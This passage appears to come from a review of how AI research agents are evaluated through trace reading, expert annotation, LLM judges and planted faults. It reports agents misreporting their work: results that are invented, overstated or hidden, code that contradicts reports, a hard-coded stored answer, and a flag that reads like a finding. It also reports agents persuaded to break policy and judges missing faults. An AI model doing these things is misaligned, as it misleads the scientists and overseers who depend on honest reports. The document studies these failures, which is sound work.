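The second task was to estimate how much dust dims the light from each component. Dust dims H-beta more than H-alpha, so the ratio of the two lines shows how much dust there is. The instructions were to use the fits from the first task, but the agent wrote new functions that fitted each line with a single Gaussian. It then set "has_broad" to false, which left its list of results for the broad component empty. The paper's author noted that this gives the impression that the agent looked for a broad component and found none, when it never tried to fit one.

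The mistake affected a later task, in which the agent calculated how much gas flows out of the galaxies each year. Its code used these relationships:

gas mass ∝ luminosity / gas density

outflow rate = gas mass × speed / radius

The line brightness, speed and radius came from the proper two-component fits, but the density and the dust correction to the luminosity came from the one-component fits. The purpose of the paper was to measure the broad component, and the mixed result did not describe it. If the one-component fits made the gas look half as dense as it was, for example, the calculated outflow rate would be twice the correct value.

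A value check could show that the outflow rate was wrong. The author could trace the error to a shortcut three tasks earlier and explain why it mattered. Someone without the background would find that difficult, because the code looks orderly and "has_broad: False" reads like a finding.

### The right shape from the wrong formula

The other annotated trace, from o3's attempt at a paper on calibrating radio receivers for cosmology, is closer to a success. The task was to compare models of increasing complexity by their Bayesian evidence, a measure of how well a model predicts the data that also penalizes unnecessary parameters. The evidence should rise steeply as the model gains the parameters it needs, then fall slowly as it gains others. The annotator calls this pattern an "Occam's cliff".

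The agent's code approximated the evidence with the formula

score = −½ N ln(RSS/N) − ½ M ln N

where N is the number of data points, M is the number of parameters and RSS is the sum of the squared errors. Suppose there are 100 data points and a necessary parameter reduces the RSS from 50 to 10. The first term rises by 50 × ln 5, or about 80, while the penalty grows by only 2.3. A further, unnecessary parameter might reduce the RSS from 10 to 9.9. The first term then rises by 0.5 and the penalty again grows by 2.3, so the score falls slightly.

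The formula can therefore produce the cliff, and the agent's results roughly showed it. But the agent's values did not match the paper's and its peak was in the wrong place, so it would score zero on a value check. The annotator wrote that the agent had replicated the "spirit" of the task, which was notable because the demonstration is not trivial.

The annotator also looked for the cause. The instructions did not explain how to calculate the evidence, but the paper gave the equation in full, so the agent could have found it. The annotator blamed both the agent's use of a different equation and its use of the sum of squared errors where the paper used the root mean squared error. The second point is less convincing, because the published code divides the sum by N, which gives the square of the root mean squared error. The choice of equation was probably the main cause.

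### Marking 773 traces step by step

Ten authors can describe failures but cannot say much about how common they are. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) had experts read far more traces. The agents in that study worked on eight kinds of problem in chemistry, materials science and physics, including running simulations, operating an atomic force microscope and identifying unknown ions in a solution.

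Two experts annotated 773 traces from GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They first discussed several traces and difficult cases to align their standards, and then only one of them read each trace. The reader gave every step the agent took at least one marker and could add comments. Of the 19 markers, six were for good behaviour, such as checking a result or abandoning an approach that wasn't working, one was for unremarkable steps, and 12 were for faults. The table shows the totals for some of the markers.

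| Marker | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt to validate a result | 791 | 642 |
| Explicit reasoning from evidence | 682 | 118 |
| Wrong reasoning | 651 | 322 |
| Repeated tool calls with nothing learned | 656 | 809 |
| Fabricated or unjustified content | 101 | 167 |
| Incoherent output | 24 | 204 |

Repeated tool calls and wrong reasoning made up more than half of the fault markers. The markers differed more between the two models than between the two sets of software that ran them.

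The table shows why it is hard to compare models with such counts. Claude has twice as many markers for wrong reasoning as GPT-4o, but it also wrote out its reasoning far more often. It has roughly one marker for explicit reasoning for each marker for wrong reasoning, while GPT-4o has about one for every three. A model that writes out more of its reasoning gives the reader more to mark as wrong, so a terse model can look better than it is.

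### Ignored evidence and untested claims

Ríos-García and colleagues' main findings come from a separate set of labels, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 applied to 626 traces. It marked where the agent formed a hypothesis, ran a test, obtained evidence, made a judgement, changed a belief or committed to an answer. It then linked these steps, for example connecting a piece of evidence to the judgement it informed. The team defined patterns of sound and unsound reasoning in the resulting networks and counted the traces that contained them.

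| Pattern | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| No belief is ever updated | 71% |
| The agent gathers evidence and does not use it | 68% |
| The agent states a hypothesis and does not test it | 53% |
| The agent revises a belief after contrary evidence | 26% |
| Several independent tests bear on one hypothesis | 7% |

One agent, for instance, was identifying a molecule from its spectra and retrieved 20 candidates, including the correct one, but then guessed structures without using the list. Another agent compared its proposed molecule with the measured spectrum and found that a signal should come from six hydrogen atoms, but the data showed three. It wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", then attributed the mismatch to the simulation and submitted the isopropyl ester anyway.

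A trace counts toward the 68% if it leaves even one result unused, so the figure does not mean that agents ignored most of their evidence. This also affects the comparison between models, because an agent that gathers more evidence has more chances to leave some of it unused. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best performer, left evidence unused in 81% of traces, compared with 35% for the much weaker GPT-OSS-120B. Leaving some results unused may be sensible, since a scientist doesn't need to act on every observation.

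### How 93% agreement can mean almost none

To check the model's labels, three experts reviewed them on 25 traces. On average, pairs of experts agreed on 92.6% of the labels, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.067, barely better than chance. The experts accepted nearly every label, so they would have agreed about 92% of the time even if each had chosen their few rejections at random.

Ríos-García and colleagues prefer another measure, PABAK (prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa), which treats chance agreement as 50% however lopsided the verdicts are:

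PABAK = 2 × 0.926 − 1 = 0.85

They describe this as substantial agreement. It supports the claim that the experts seldom thought a label was wrong, but it doesn't show that they could agree on which labels were wrong, and the detailed results suggest they could not. Two of the experts reviewed the same 433 links between steps. One rejected about 56 and the other rejected one. The two disagreed on 57 links, so the link the second expert rejected was not among those the first rejected.

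The second expert may have trusted the model's labels too much, or the first may have been too strict. The pattern of unused evidence also depends on links being absent, so if the model overlooked a link, sound reasoning would look like ignored evidence. The agreement figures appear to cover only the steps and links that the model marked, so they would not count any it missed.

Independent readers who start from an unmarked trace can disagree much more. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), 22 graduate students in computer science looked for the step that caused a long run to fail. Two students who read the same trace chose the same step 40.3% of the time and came within five steps of each other 50.3% of the time. In 38.1% of pairs, the answers were more than 20 steps apart.

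Careful readers may still disagree this often. If an agent misreads a file at step 10 and ignores a warning about it at step 40, either step could reasonably count as the cause. Readers would probably agree more often on whether the run contained a serious error at all. A study with one reader per trace can't show which of its labels another expert would have placed at a different step.

### How long a reader needs

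The clearest published reading times come from studies of general-purpose and coding agents, not scientific ones. *TRAIL* (2025) reports times for traces from GAIA, a test of general assistants, and from SWE-bench, a test of software engineering. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three experts read each of 289 runs by teams of agents.

| Traces | One reader | With checking |
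|---|---|---|
| *TRAIL*, general assistants | 30 minutes | 110 minutes |
| *TRAIL*, software engineering | 40 minutes | 120 minutes |
| *Rethinking Failure Attribution*, 8 steps on average | 14 minutes | 42 minutes for three readers |
| *Rethinking Failure Attribution*, 33 steps on average | 31 minutes | 93 minutes for three readers |

Reading can go faster. *MAADBench* (2026) cites an earlier study in which three experts spent a combined 84.3 hours on 184 traces, or about 27 minutes per trace.

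*TRAIL*'s extra time went into four rounds of verification, which changed between 5% and 6% of the labelled steps. Its researchers take this as a sign of high agreement, but the checkers were again reviewing existing labels.

The figures for teams of agents allow a rough estimate of the time needed to read a longer trace. The longer runs had 25 more steps and took 17 more minutes to read, which implies about 40 seconds per step plus a fixed 8 or 9 minutes. At that rate, a trace of 92 steps, the average in Fei and colleagues' study of research agents, would take a little over an hour. One reader would need about 950 hours for all 800 of their runs.

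The true figure for scientific work could be much higher, because a step may contain a hundred lines of analysis code, and the reader may have to look up an equation in the paper or rerun part of the calculation. It could be lower for authors reading attempts at their own papers, since they know where the difficult parts are.

### Knowing the answer, and growing tired

That familiarity can also bias readers. An author knows what the result should be, and the students in *LongRCA Bench* could see whether the run had failed. The readers in *CodeTracer* also had the reference solution. Knowing these things makes errors easier to find, but it can also make them look more obvious than they were, and it encourages readers to search hardest when the answer is wrong. Readers could therefore miss two errors that cancel out and leave the final number looking right.

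An author may also penalize a valid alternative because it differs from the published method, as can happen with a rubric. In new research, nobody knows the answer in advance, so experts would probably do worse there than these readers did. Hiding the outcome from readers, as the protocol in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* hides automatic results, would make the test more realistic, although authors can't forget their own findings.

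Fatigue is another likely source of error. The three experts in *Rethinking Failure Attribution* each spent about 115 hours reading, nearly three working weeks. Over that time, a reader may become less attentive or start to see familiar faults that aren't there. Researchers could check for this by shuffling the traces and repeating a few early ones, unannounced, near the end.

How researchers assign traces to readers also matters. *CodeTracer* gave each reader all 15 runs of a task, which helped the reader learn the task and compare how agents approached it. But a strict reader will make the task look harder than it is. Assigning one reader to each model would be worse, because nobody could separate the model's faults from the reader's standards.

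Finding enough expert readers is hard. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), a collection of traces from AI agents doing science, had two language models rate 60 of them and left a study with three human experts for later. The models agreed least about whether the work was correct, which is where an expert would be most useful.

### Errors that only a few people can see

Even a rested expert who doesn't know the result may lack the knowledge to spot an error. An astrophysicist who studies black holes might not notice that an agent had fitted one Gaussian instead of two to a galaxy's spectral lines. In *candid thoughts on ReplicationBench*, Ye worries that AI agents will one day produce large amounts of subtly wrong work that looks passable to almost everyone, including people with degrees in the field.

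Ye proposes an experiment to find out how serious the problem is. Researchers would show traces with subtle failures to lay people, astrophysicists from other subfields and specialists in the exact subfield. If the astrophysicists from other subfields found nearly as many errors as the specialists, evaluators could recruit from a much larger pool. If not, a trace approved by an astrophysicist from another subfield might still contain serious mistakes.

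Nobody appears to have run this test. Hwang and colleagues came closest when they compared general researchers with deep specialists, but they measured how often each group agreed with an LLM judge on written reports, not how many errors each group found in traces. Until someone runs the test, "checked by an expert" could mean very different things depending on the expert.

Ye also asks how to help specialists quickly find, among thousands of lines of output, the subtle errors they could recognize. This is an example of what AI safety researchers call scalable oversight, the problem of supervising work that is too long or difficult for people to check unaided.

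## Using language models to read traces at scale

Evaluators with hundreds of long traces usually divide the reading between people and a language model. Experts first read a sample, note what went wrong and group their notes into a list of failure types. The language model then uses that list to label the remaining traces. The evaluators compare the model's labels with the experts' on traces that both have read. Counting the labels shows how often each type of failure occurs, which a few readers could hardly work out by hand.

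The experts may leave a type of failure off their list, the model may misapply the list, and the traces in the final comparison may be easier or more familiar than the rest.

### From expert notes to 45 failure patterns

Fei and colleagues followed this procedure for 800 traces. Eight combinations of a model and agent software each attempted the same 100 research tasks once. Experts read complete traces, along with the code, data files and final reports, and wrote down any failure they saw. They grouped and split their notes until further reading produced nothing new, and ended with 45 failure patterns. Some belong to one stage of research, such as a hypothesis that no result could disprove, while others span several, such as a small early error that spoils the later work.

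To test whether people could apply the list consistently, three experts independently labelled 50 traces that covered all eight combinations. They then clarified the definitions and labelled again, reaching a kappa of 0.85 in the fifth round. That is high for such a long list, but the experts appear to have used the same 50 traces in every round, so they would probably agree less on traces they had never discussed.

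Agreement also varied between patterns. It is easier to agree that a code file contradicts a report than that an agent reasoned too narrowly, so Fei and colleagues treat the 13 patterns about depth of reasoning as less certain than the others.

### A judge that opens the files

For the full set, the team used Claude Opus 5 as a judge that worked as an agent. For each run, the judge had the task, the complete log and the files left behind by the agent being judged. On some tasks it also had the scoring program and the correct answers. Logs could exceed four million characters, so the judge used a search tool to find relevant passages. It could also rerun small calculations.

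The judge first wrote a free-form analysis without seeing the 45 patterns. It went through the stages of research in order and had to cite a log line, a file or a number for every problem. In a second pass, a model matched each problem to one pattern or none. Nine rules guarded against mistakes from earlier rounds. For example, the judge had to assess the final code rather than an abandoned draft, and search the log for every source the report cited.

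On the 50 traces, this judge's agreement with the experts had a kappa of 0.75. Its precision was 85.4% and its recall 80.7%, so it missed about one in five of the failures the experts had marked. The transcript-only judge from the first section had a kappa of 0.53 and a recall of 63.5%. Fei and colleagues attribute the improvement to the files, but the transcript-only judge also lacked the detailed rubric, so the comparison can't separate the two causes.

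### What the judge found

| Failure | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent identifies a serious flaw in its work and does not correct it | 82.5% |
| The report overstates the findings or hides negative results | 78.1% |
| The conclusion does not follow from the method | 77.5% |
| The code differs from the method in the report | 72.1% |
| The test could hardly fail, for example because the agent generated the data | 69.0% |
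| Nobody could trace a claim in the report to the code or logs | 60.5% |
| The code has unhandled errors or unstable calculations | 25.8% |
| The agent invents results | 15.6% |

The first row is the study's most striking result. In one chemistry run, the agent noted in its own review that its sampling setup forced the control calculation to give exactly zero, but it still presented the contrast with that zero as its main finding. However, this pattern is one of the 13 about depth of reasoning, where the labels are less certain.

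The rates may also be too high because the judge had a quota of problems to find. Its instructions specified 25 to 40 separate problems per run, and a program normally rejected an analysis with fewer than 28. After a rejection, the judge had to find at least five more than before. The team lowered these requirements for runs that left little to analyse.

The published figures give weak evidence of this inflation. If the experts marked a share p of all possible labels as failures, the judge missed 0.193p and, given its precision, wrongly added about 0.138p. Its total error rate was 7.9%, so p is about 0.079/0.331 = 0.24, or 11 of the 45 patterns per trace. The judge must have marked slightly fewer than that on the same 50 traces, but it marked an average of 15.9 across all 800. The 50 traces may have had unusually few failures, or the team may have counted labels differently in the two cases.

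Comparisons between agents are probably more reliable, since the same strict judge graded every agent. The average ranged from 14.0 failure patterns per run for Claude Opus 4.8 to 18.2 for Qwen3.7-Max. But Claude Opus 4.8, which had the fewest, comes from the same company as the judge, and Fei and colleagues report no test for self-preference. They also give no agreement figures for individual patterns, so some rows of the table may be much more accurate than others.

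### Claims that a report alone conceals

In two of Fei and colleagues' cases, a run's files contradicted a plausible report. In one, the agent removed half of a neural network's connections and reported that the network then used about 596 picojoules of energy. The results file gave 1,191.4, the same as for the full network. The agent had halved the number in the text because it assumed the hardware would skip the missing connections.

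In another run, on historical texts about heredity, the agent's report described a cross-check against a catalogue of 30 items from one text and 14 from another. The code contained no catalogue, only 10 and 11 features the agent had scored itself. A grader that did not compare the report with the code gave this run full marks.

A judge that reads the code may still miss a problem unless it follows which parts run. One task asked for a search through possible designs for correcting errors in a quantum computer. The agent submitted a working search, but by default the program returned a stored answer and ran the search only if someone changed a setting.

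Even a careful comparison of an agent's report, code and logs can't reveal ideas the agent never had. If the agent tests one hypothesis and never thinks of a rival, all three may still be consistent.

### Planting a fault

Judges can also be tested on faults planted by researchers, as well as against experts' labels. *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes REFLECT, which measures whether judges react to such faults. The team started with traces and reports from web research agents. A language model rewrote one step or passage to introduce a particular fault and left the rest unchanged. Two people then checked that the fault was present in the new version and absent from the original, and that the edit had caused no other major problem.

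This produced 272 pairs of traces and 200 pairs of reports. A judge scored the two versions in each pair separately and succeeded only if it scored the original higher. The table shows four judges' success rates as percentages.

| Planted fault | GPT-OSS-120B | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning: analysis | 57.5 | 15.0 | 40.0 | 30.0 |
| Reasoning: structure | 48.3 | 20.7 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
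| Reasoning: faithfulness | 38.0 | 21.1 | 33.8 | 19.7 |
| Tool use: structure | 36.4 | 81.8 | 90.9 | 63.6 |
| Tool use: faithfulness | 28.4 | 49.3 | 55.2 | 59.7 |
| Tool use: groundedness | 24.1 | 51.9 | 37.0 | 46.3 |
| Report: relevance | 43.1 | 29.3 | 39.7 | 39.7 |
| Report: faithfulness | 43.4 | 37.3 | 33.7 | 51.8 |
| Report: expression | 43.3 | 26.7 | 36.7 | 43.3 |
| Report: synthesis | 65.5 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 55.2 |

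None of the 14 judges caught more than 45.7% of reasoning faults, 54.5% of tool-use faults or 47.5% of report faults. They had different weaknesses. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, caught the most reasoning faults but only 27.3% of tool-use faults, while Claude Opus 4.7 caught 53.0% of tool-use faults but only 19.3% of reasoning faults. The 90.9% in the table is a rough estimate because, judging from the percentages, there were only 11 faults of that type.

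These rates probably understate how often the judges detected the planted fault. A tie counts as a miss, even if the judge detected the fault but rated it as minor and gave both versions a 7. The originals could also contain other faults that mattered more than the planted one.

When judges scored individual steps instead of whole traces, GPT-5.4's success rate on reasoning faults rose from 37.1% to 55.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 24.1% to 55.4%. But some faults, such as shallow reflection, were easier to detect in the whole trace, so an evaluator may need to judge at both levels.

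### Comparing judges with chemists

Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, give a more favourable picture. Their agents had to work out which of 20 mechanisms a simulated chemical reaction followed. An agent could run five experiments, choosing the starting concentrations for each. After each experiment, it saw how well every mechanism fitted the data so far.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored the agents' reasoning from 0 to 2 on four steps. For predictive reasoning, they scored whether the agent predicted how the results would differ between mechanisms. For experiment design, they scored whether the proposed experiment tested the difference the agent had identified. Two researchers with chemistry expertise independently scored 60 traces on these two steps. The table gives the rank correlations between the researchers' scores and the models' average.

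| Step and level | Between experts | Expert 1 and judges | Expert 2 and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive reasoning, single traces | 0.651 | 0.590 | 0.723 |
| Predictive reasoning, model averages | 0.940 | 0.862 | 0.920 |
| Experiment design, single traces | 0.727 | 0.407 | 0.535 |
| Experiment design, model averages | 0.596 | 0.579 | 0.820 |

On predictive reasoning, the judges agreed with each expert about as well as the experts agreed with each other. On experiment design, the judges did clearly worse on single traces. The judges and experts agreed more closely on each model's average score, because it covers six traces and individual errors partly cancel out. But there were only ten models, and the 95% confidence interval for the experts' agreement with each other on average design scores runs from −0.26 to 0.91.

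The judges also had an easier task than Fei and colleagues' judge, because each trace contained the agent's reasoning in one round of experiments rather than an entire study with code and data.

Another result raises doubts about what the scores measure. When Kuroki and colleagues explicitly told nine of the models to follow the four steps, all nine had higher average scores for predictive reasoning. The models' success at identifying the mechanism did not clearly change, with differences between −5.5 and +4.5 percentage points. The agents apparently got better at writing down predictions but not at choosing experiments.

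The judges agreed with the experts less on experiment design than on predictive reasoning, yet experiment design scores correlated more strongly with accuracy across the ten models (0.92 compared with 0.74). With so few models the difference could be chance, but close agreement with experts doesn't guarantee that a score predicts results.

### Why the two tests can disagree

Researchers can test a judge by planting faults in traces or by comparing its findings with those of experts. Because they know where a planted fault is, they can catch the judge missing something that experts might miss too. But they chose the fault themselves, so the test does not show how often it occurs in real work. A comparison with experts uses naturally occurring faults but treats the experts' findings as correct, so an error that both the judge and the experts overlook counts as agreement.

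A judge can also miss many faults and still compare agents correctly. Suppose agent A makes a serious error in 40 of 100 runs and agent B in 20. A judge that catches half of each agent's errors and raises no false alarms will flag 20 runs for A and 10 for B. It misses 30 errors but still gets the ranking and the ratio right. The same judge would be a poor choice for deciding whether a particular analysis is fit to publish.

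As with leniency, the comparison fails if the judge treats the agents differently. If it finds 20 of A's 40 errors and all 20 of B's, the two agents appear to have made the same number.

Rank correlation ignores the overall level of the scores. A judge that scores every trace half a point above the expert would correlate perfectly with the expert but make failures look rarer than they are. Anyone who wants to publish failure rates therefore also needs precision and recall.

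### Failure tags on scientists' own requests

In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested models on requests from users of K-Dense Web, their company's research-agent service. They took the first message from 178 sessions, with any attached files, and gave it to nine models, producing 1,602 runs. The requests had no reference answers. For each run, three LLM judges received the final answer and a digest of the tool calls and errors, opened the files the run had produced, and chose any that applied from a fixed list of 16 failure tags.

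The most common tag was overclaiming, on 31.4% of the judges' assessments, followed by missing output files (22.6%), shallow analysis (17.7%), runs that were cut off (16.4%) and stopping too early (12.5%).

The judges often disagreed about overclaiming. At least one of them gave the tag to 54.4% of runs, at least two to 26.9%, and all three to 12.9%. All three agreed on 58.5% of runs, including the 45.6% that none of them tagged. On the other 41.5%, only one of the three pairs of judges agreed, so the average agreement between two judges was 72% (a kappa of about 0.36).

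An evaluator could defend any of those three percentages as the rate of overclaiming. No scientists labelled the runs, so there is no way to tell which is closest to an expert's view.

A failure rate from an LLM judge depends on the judge's instructions as well as on the agents. Fei and colleagues report a much higher rate, 78.1%, for a similar failure, but their tasks and models differed, their category explicitly covered hidden negative results, and their judge had to find dozens of problems in each run. The higher rate therefore does not mean that their agents were less honest.

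### The argument that evaluators must read logs

Kirgis and colleagues argue that credible evaluation requires log analysis, the systematic study of an agent's inputs, actions and outputs. People who rely on a benchmark score assume that it reflects the agent's ability, that this ability will carry over to real use, and that the agent will act safely. The score can't confirm any of this. The agent may have found the answer online, failed because of a broken tool, or reached the right result through dangerous actions.

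Their main example is the airline version of TauBench, a customer-service benchmark. Using an LLM search followed by manual checks, they found errors or ambiguities in 25 of its 50 tasks. Across 13 models, the average share of tasks solved in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0% after they removed the flawed tasks. The models must therefore have averaged 1.6% on the removed tasks. The search had started with tasks that nearly every agent failed, so removing them was bound to raise the scores, and the evidence that they were faulty comes from the manual checks.

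The traces also showed a difference between two models with similar scores. Simulated customers persuaded GPT-4 Turbo to break the airline's policy about four times as often as they persuaded Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that designers can't rely on building better benchmarks, because nobody can foresee every shortcut an agent will find. They also argue that it matters how an agent reached a correct result, because a benchmark is supposed to predict future behaviour, and a shortcut that worked once may fail after a small change in the task.

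The remaining objection is that LLM judges are expensive and bring back the problems of automatic grading. Kirgis and colleagues respond that looking for a specific behaviour is much easier than carrying out the whole task, and that reading a few traces closely is worth more than paying for extra runs. Their response is convincing for conspicuous behaviour, such as opening a file that contains the answers, but less convincing for subtle errors of reasoning, which the judges in *Time to REFLECT* often failed to penalize.

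### How to carry out a log analysis

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, describe a practical procedure. The first four steps are about preparation:

1. **Define the purpose.** The evaluator might ask why an agent failed, or whether the evaluation itself worked.
2. **Organize the logs.** This includes standardizing formats and deciding what to do with incomplete runs.
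3. **Explore the logs.** Someone reads a varied sample by hand before automating anything.
4. **Refine the question.** The evaluator turns the general question into signals that a person or program can detect.

Later steps include building scanners, which are programs or language models that look for those signals, and analysing the results statistically.

The second step can change the findings. In *K-Bench*, two models had more than half of their runs cut off, and two others had none cut off. Brueckner and colleagues point out that removing the cut-off runs would make the weakest models look better.

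For the third step, Dubois and colleagues suggest including cases just above or below the pass mark. They also recommend checking agents that succeeded in suspiciously few steps or solved hard tasks while failing easy ones. In ReplicationBench, for example, a correct answer after two minutes on a task that should take an expert weeks would be worth checking.

Their worked example began with unexpectedly low scores on a set of cybersecurity tasks. The team read traces by hand and found that some agents had refused to carry out key steps. A simple scanner searched for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", but it missed refusals in other words. The team therefore narrowed its question to whether refusals were causing the failures, and looked for a better way to detect refusals.

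Kirgis and colleagues add that evaluators should check the final labels against human labels, preferably on traces they did not use to write the instructions. The accuracy they need depends on the purpose. When they are looking for a rare and dangerous action, avoiding missed cases matters most, because they can remove false alarms by hand. Missed cases and false alarms both distort an estimate of how common a failure is.

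### What a fixed list leaves out

Labels make failures countable by leaving out the details. In the ReplicationBench trace where the agent fitted one curve instead of two to each spectral line, a judge might choose the label "the code differs from the method". That label would be correct, but an astronomer could not learn from it that the final outflow rate no longer described the gas the paper was about.

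Labels also don't show how much an error matters. One of Fei and colleagues' agents used the wrong dimension of a table when averaging weather-forecast errors, which made every forecast error about 1.41 times too large. The absolute values were wrong, but the comparison between forecasting systems was unaffected. Whether the mistake was serious depends on which result a scientist needed.

The number of labels can also exceed the number of separate mistakes. For example, a made-up dataset can lead to a circular test, an overstated conclusion and a missing limitation, which are three patterns on Fei and colleagues' list.

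To catch failures that no label covers, Dubois and colleagues suggest adding an "other" category and asking the model to explain each use of it. Fei and colleagues go further with a two-pass design, in which the judge writes down problems before it sees the list of patterns. They tracked how many problems fitted no pattern, and added a new pattern when the same unlabelled behaviour kept recurring.

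This protects only against failures that the judge or the experts can recognize. The 800 runs covered seven scientific fields, and the three experts are unlikely to have been specialists in all of them. The 45 patterns, such as circular tests and weak baselines, are not specific to any field, so a specialist's objection, such as the wrong number of curves for a spectral line, would have to fit under one of these general headings. If neither the judge nor the experts had noticed the problem, the list would have looked just as complete.

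## What each method detects in the same work

Most of the studies so far applied one grading method to one set of runs, so any difference between their findings could come from the agents or the tasks. Applying two methods to the same work, or showing a grader more of the record, allows a fairer comparison, but only a few studies have done this.

### How much a grade can convey

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. A pass/fail mark therefore conveys at most one bit, and it conveys less when one verdict is more common than the other. If a grader passes a share p of submissions, the average information per verdict is

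H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass/fail verdict carries an average of 0.76 bits of information when 22% of submissions pass, which is about the best average score on ReplicationBench. If every submission fails, the verdicts can't be used to tell which ones are better.

A rubric with k yes/no criteria conveys at most k bits, and less if the criteria tend to pass or fail together. If half of the runs meet each of two criteria and the two verdicts agree 90% of the time, together they convey 1 + H(0.1) = 1.47 bits instead of 2, where H is the binary entropy function. The judge's mistakes reduce the information further. If the work meets half of the criteria and the judge gets one verdict in six wrong, as PaperBench's judge did, each verdict conveys about 0.35 bits about whether the work meets that criterion.

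An expert's comments have no such limit, but most of their detail disappears when someone sorts them into categories to compare agents.

A criterion's usefulness depends on whether the extra information it provides would change a prediction or a decision, not on how many bits it conveys. Checking whether a script has an even number of lines conveys nearly a full bit but is worthless. A check that finds invented data in 1% of runs conveys only 0.08 bits on average, but it could be the most important item on the score sheet.

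### What a trace score adds to a known result

In *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on a software task. In 1,255 runs, small open-weight models tried to write a test that would catch a known bug in a Python program. A developer could see at once whether the test ran and failed on the faulty code, as it should, and how much the run had cost. A hidden check also required the test to pass once the bug was removed, pass again on a repeat, and still fail when the faulty program was changed in an unrelated way. Of the 722 tests that ran and failed on the faulty code, only 208 passed the hidden check. Most of the others had failed on the faulty code for reasons unrelated to the bug.

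Five judge models scored the traces without seeing either outcome. The team measured predictions by AUC, the probability of ranking a randomly chosen good test above a randomly chosen bad one (0.5 for guessing). Adding the largest judge's score to the visible result and the cost raised the AUC by 0.05, while the other four judges made no clear difference. Eight simple counts, such as how many files the agent read and how often it ran its own test, accounted for most of that gain. With the counts included, the largest judge added only 0.02, and the true gain may be zero.

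When the largest judge was given the visible result, the AUC of its score alone rose by 0.10. A trace score can therefore look accurate partly because it repeats information the evaluator already had.

All five judges were versions of Qwen3 with at most 32 billion parameters, much weaker than the models that now grade scientific work. The task was writing software tests, which is not research. Yan and colleagues also reduced each trace to an average of five ratings. An astronomer's note that an agent fitted the wrong number of curves may do little to predict success, but someone can use it to repair the analysis.

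Ríos-García and colleagues argue that grading by outcome cannot detect the reasoning failures they found. Their results by type of task give this some support. Agents left evidence unused in 82% of traces on tasks with a well-defined procedure, such as running a simulation, but in only 60% on tasks that required hypothesis testing, such as identifying unknown ions. Yet success rates were higher on the procedural tasks. The best agents scored close to perfect on some of the guided procedural tasks but stayed below 60% on the hardest hypothesis-driven ones.

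One explanation is that agents can reach correct answers despite poor reasoning. Another is that an agent following a fixed procedure can safely ignore much of what it sees. Comparing successful and failed runs on the same tasks would help to distinguish between these explanations. Repeated runs offer a partial test that doesn't require reading traces. On two of the hypothesis-driven problems, the probability that all four to six attempts succeeded was below 5%, which shows that the agents were unreliable but doesn't explain why.

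*Position* (2026), a paper on AI scientists that defend claims their own data contradict, argues that an agent with the wrong mechanism for a correct result cannot predict where its claim will stop working. Checking the result under the original conditions would not expose the wrong mechanism.

### Credit for code that produced no results

PaperBench's rubric trees give separate credit for writing code, running it and matching the paper's results, so they show what a grade based only on results would miss. The table gives percentage scores reported by Starace and colleagues for three set-ups of OpenAI's o1 and for people with doctoral training in machine learning.

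| Who did the work | Code | Execution | Matching results |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, free to stop early | 19.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 |
| o1, made to work for the full 12 hours | 43.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| o1, made to work for 36 hours | 42.4 | 7.4 | 1.4 |
| Best of three people, on three papers | 72.4 | 20.4 | 8.9 |

A results-only grade would be zero for both 12-hour set-ups. It would hide that o1's code score more than doubled when the team stopped it from finishing early and told it to work one step at a time. Even the best human attempts would score only 8.9%.

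It is less clear that this progress deserved credit. o1's score for code rose but its score for execution did not, so it wrote more of the right code without running more of the experiments. The scripts that agents submitted ran for an average of 5.5 minutes, although the team allowed 12 hours and the papers would take an expert days to replicate, so most of the scripts probably didn't attempt the full experiments. Agents may also have lost some credit because a submission with no script automatically scores zero for both execution and results.

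None of o1's 12-hour attempts was useful to a scientist who wants to know whether a finding holds up, but the partial credit was informative for a developer. On a few papers, o1 led the human participants at first, but its score levelled off after about an hour, and the people overtook it after 24 hours. Result matching alone would have given o1 almost all zeros.

Combining the three types of credit into one score can mislead readers. The version of o1 that had to use its full 12 hours matched none of the results, but its overall replication score is 24.4%, which a reader could easily take to mean that it replicated about a quarter of them. Reporting the three scores separately would keep the information without giving that impression.

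### Fifteen problems without a known answer

*Into the Unknown* moves from replication to research that nobody has done yet. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, helped build 15 tasks from published or forthcoming papers. An author of each paper proposed a follow-up study and the conditions it would have to meet. One task is to find how much hardware noise a quantum computing method can tolerate before its output fails. The tasks have no reference answers, so they can't be graded by exact match.

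Claude Opus 5 turned the scientists' ideas into instructions and rubrics, and the scientists then made 112 edits. Some of the edits removed narrow criteria under which sound work could fail. For example, a draft criterion for a model of the forces between atoms required the software setting "bzeroflag=1". The scientist replaced it with the physical condition that an isolated atom has zero energy, which an agent could satisfy with other software.

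Nine agents attempted all 15 tasks, with no time limit and up to five rounds to improve their work. They received the original paper, its code and data, and every condition they would have to meet. Each submission consisted of a paper, code and logs, and a valid one had to pass three tests:

- **Integrity:** the paper's claims agree with the code and the recorded evidence.
- **Completeness:** the submission contains everything the task asked for.
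- **Sufficiency:** the study meets the scientist's conditions for success.

None of the 135 submissions was valid. The integrity check alone rejected 114 of them. In 90 submissions the paper did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the paper claimed work that the agent had not done. Only one submission was complete, and none met all the conditions for success.

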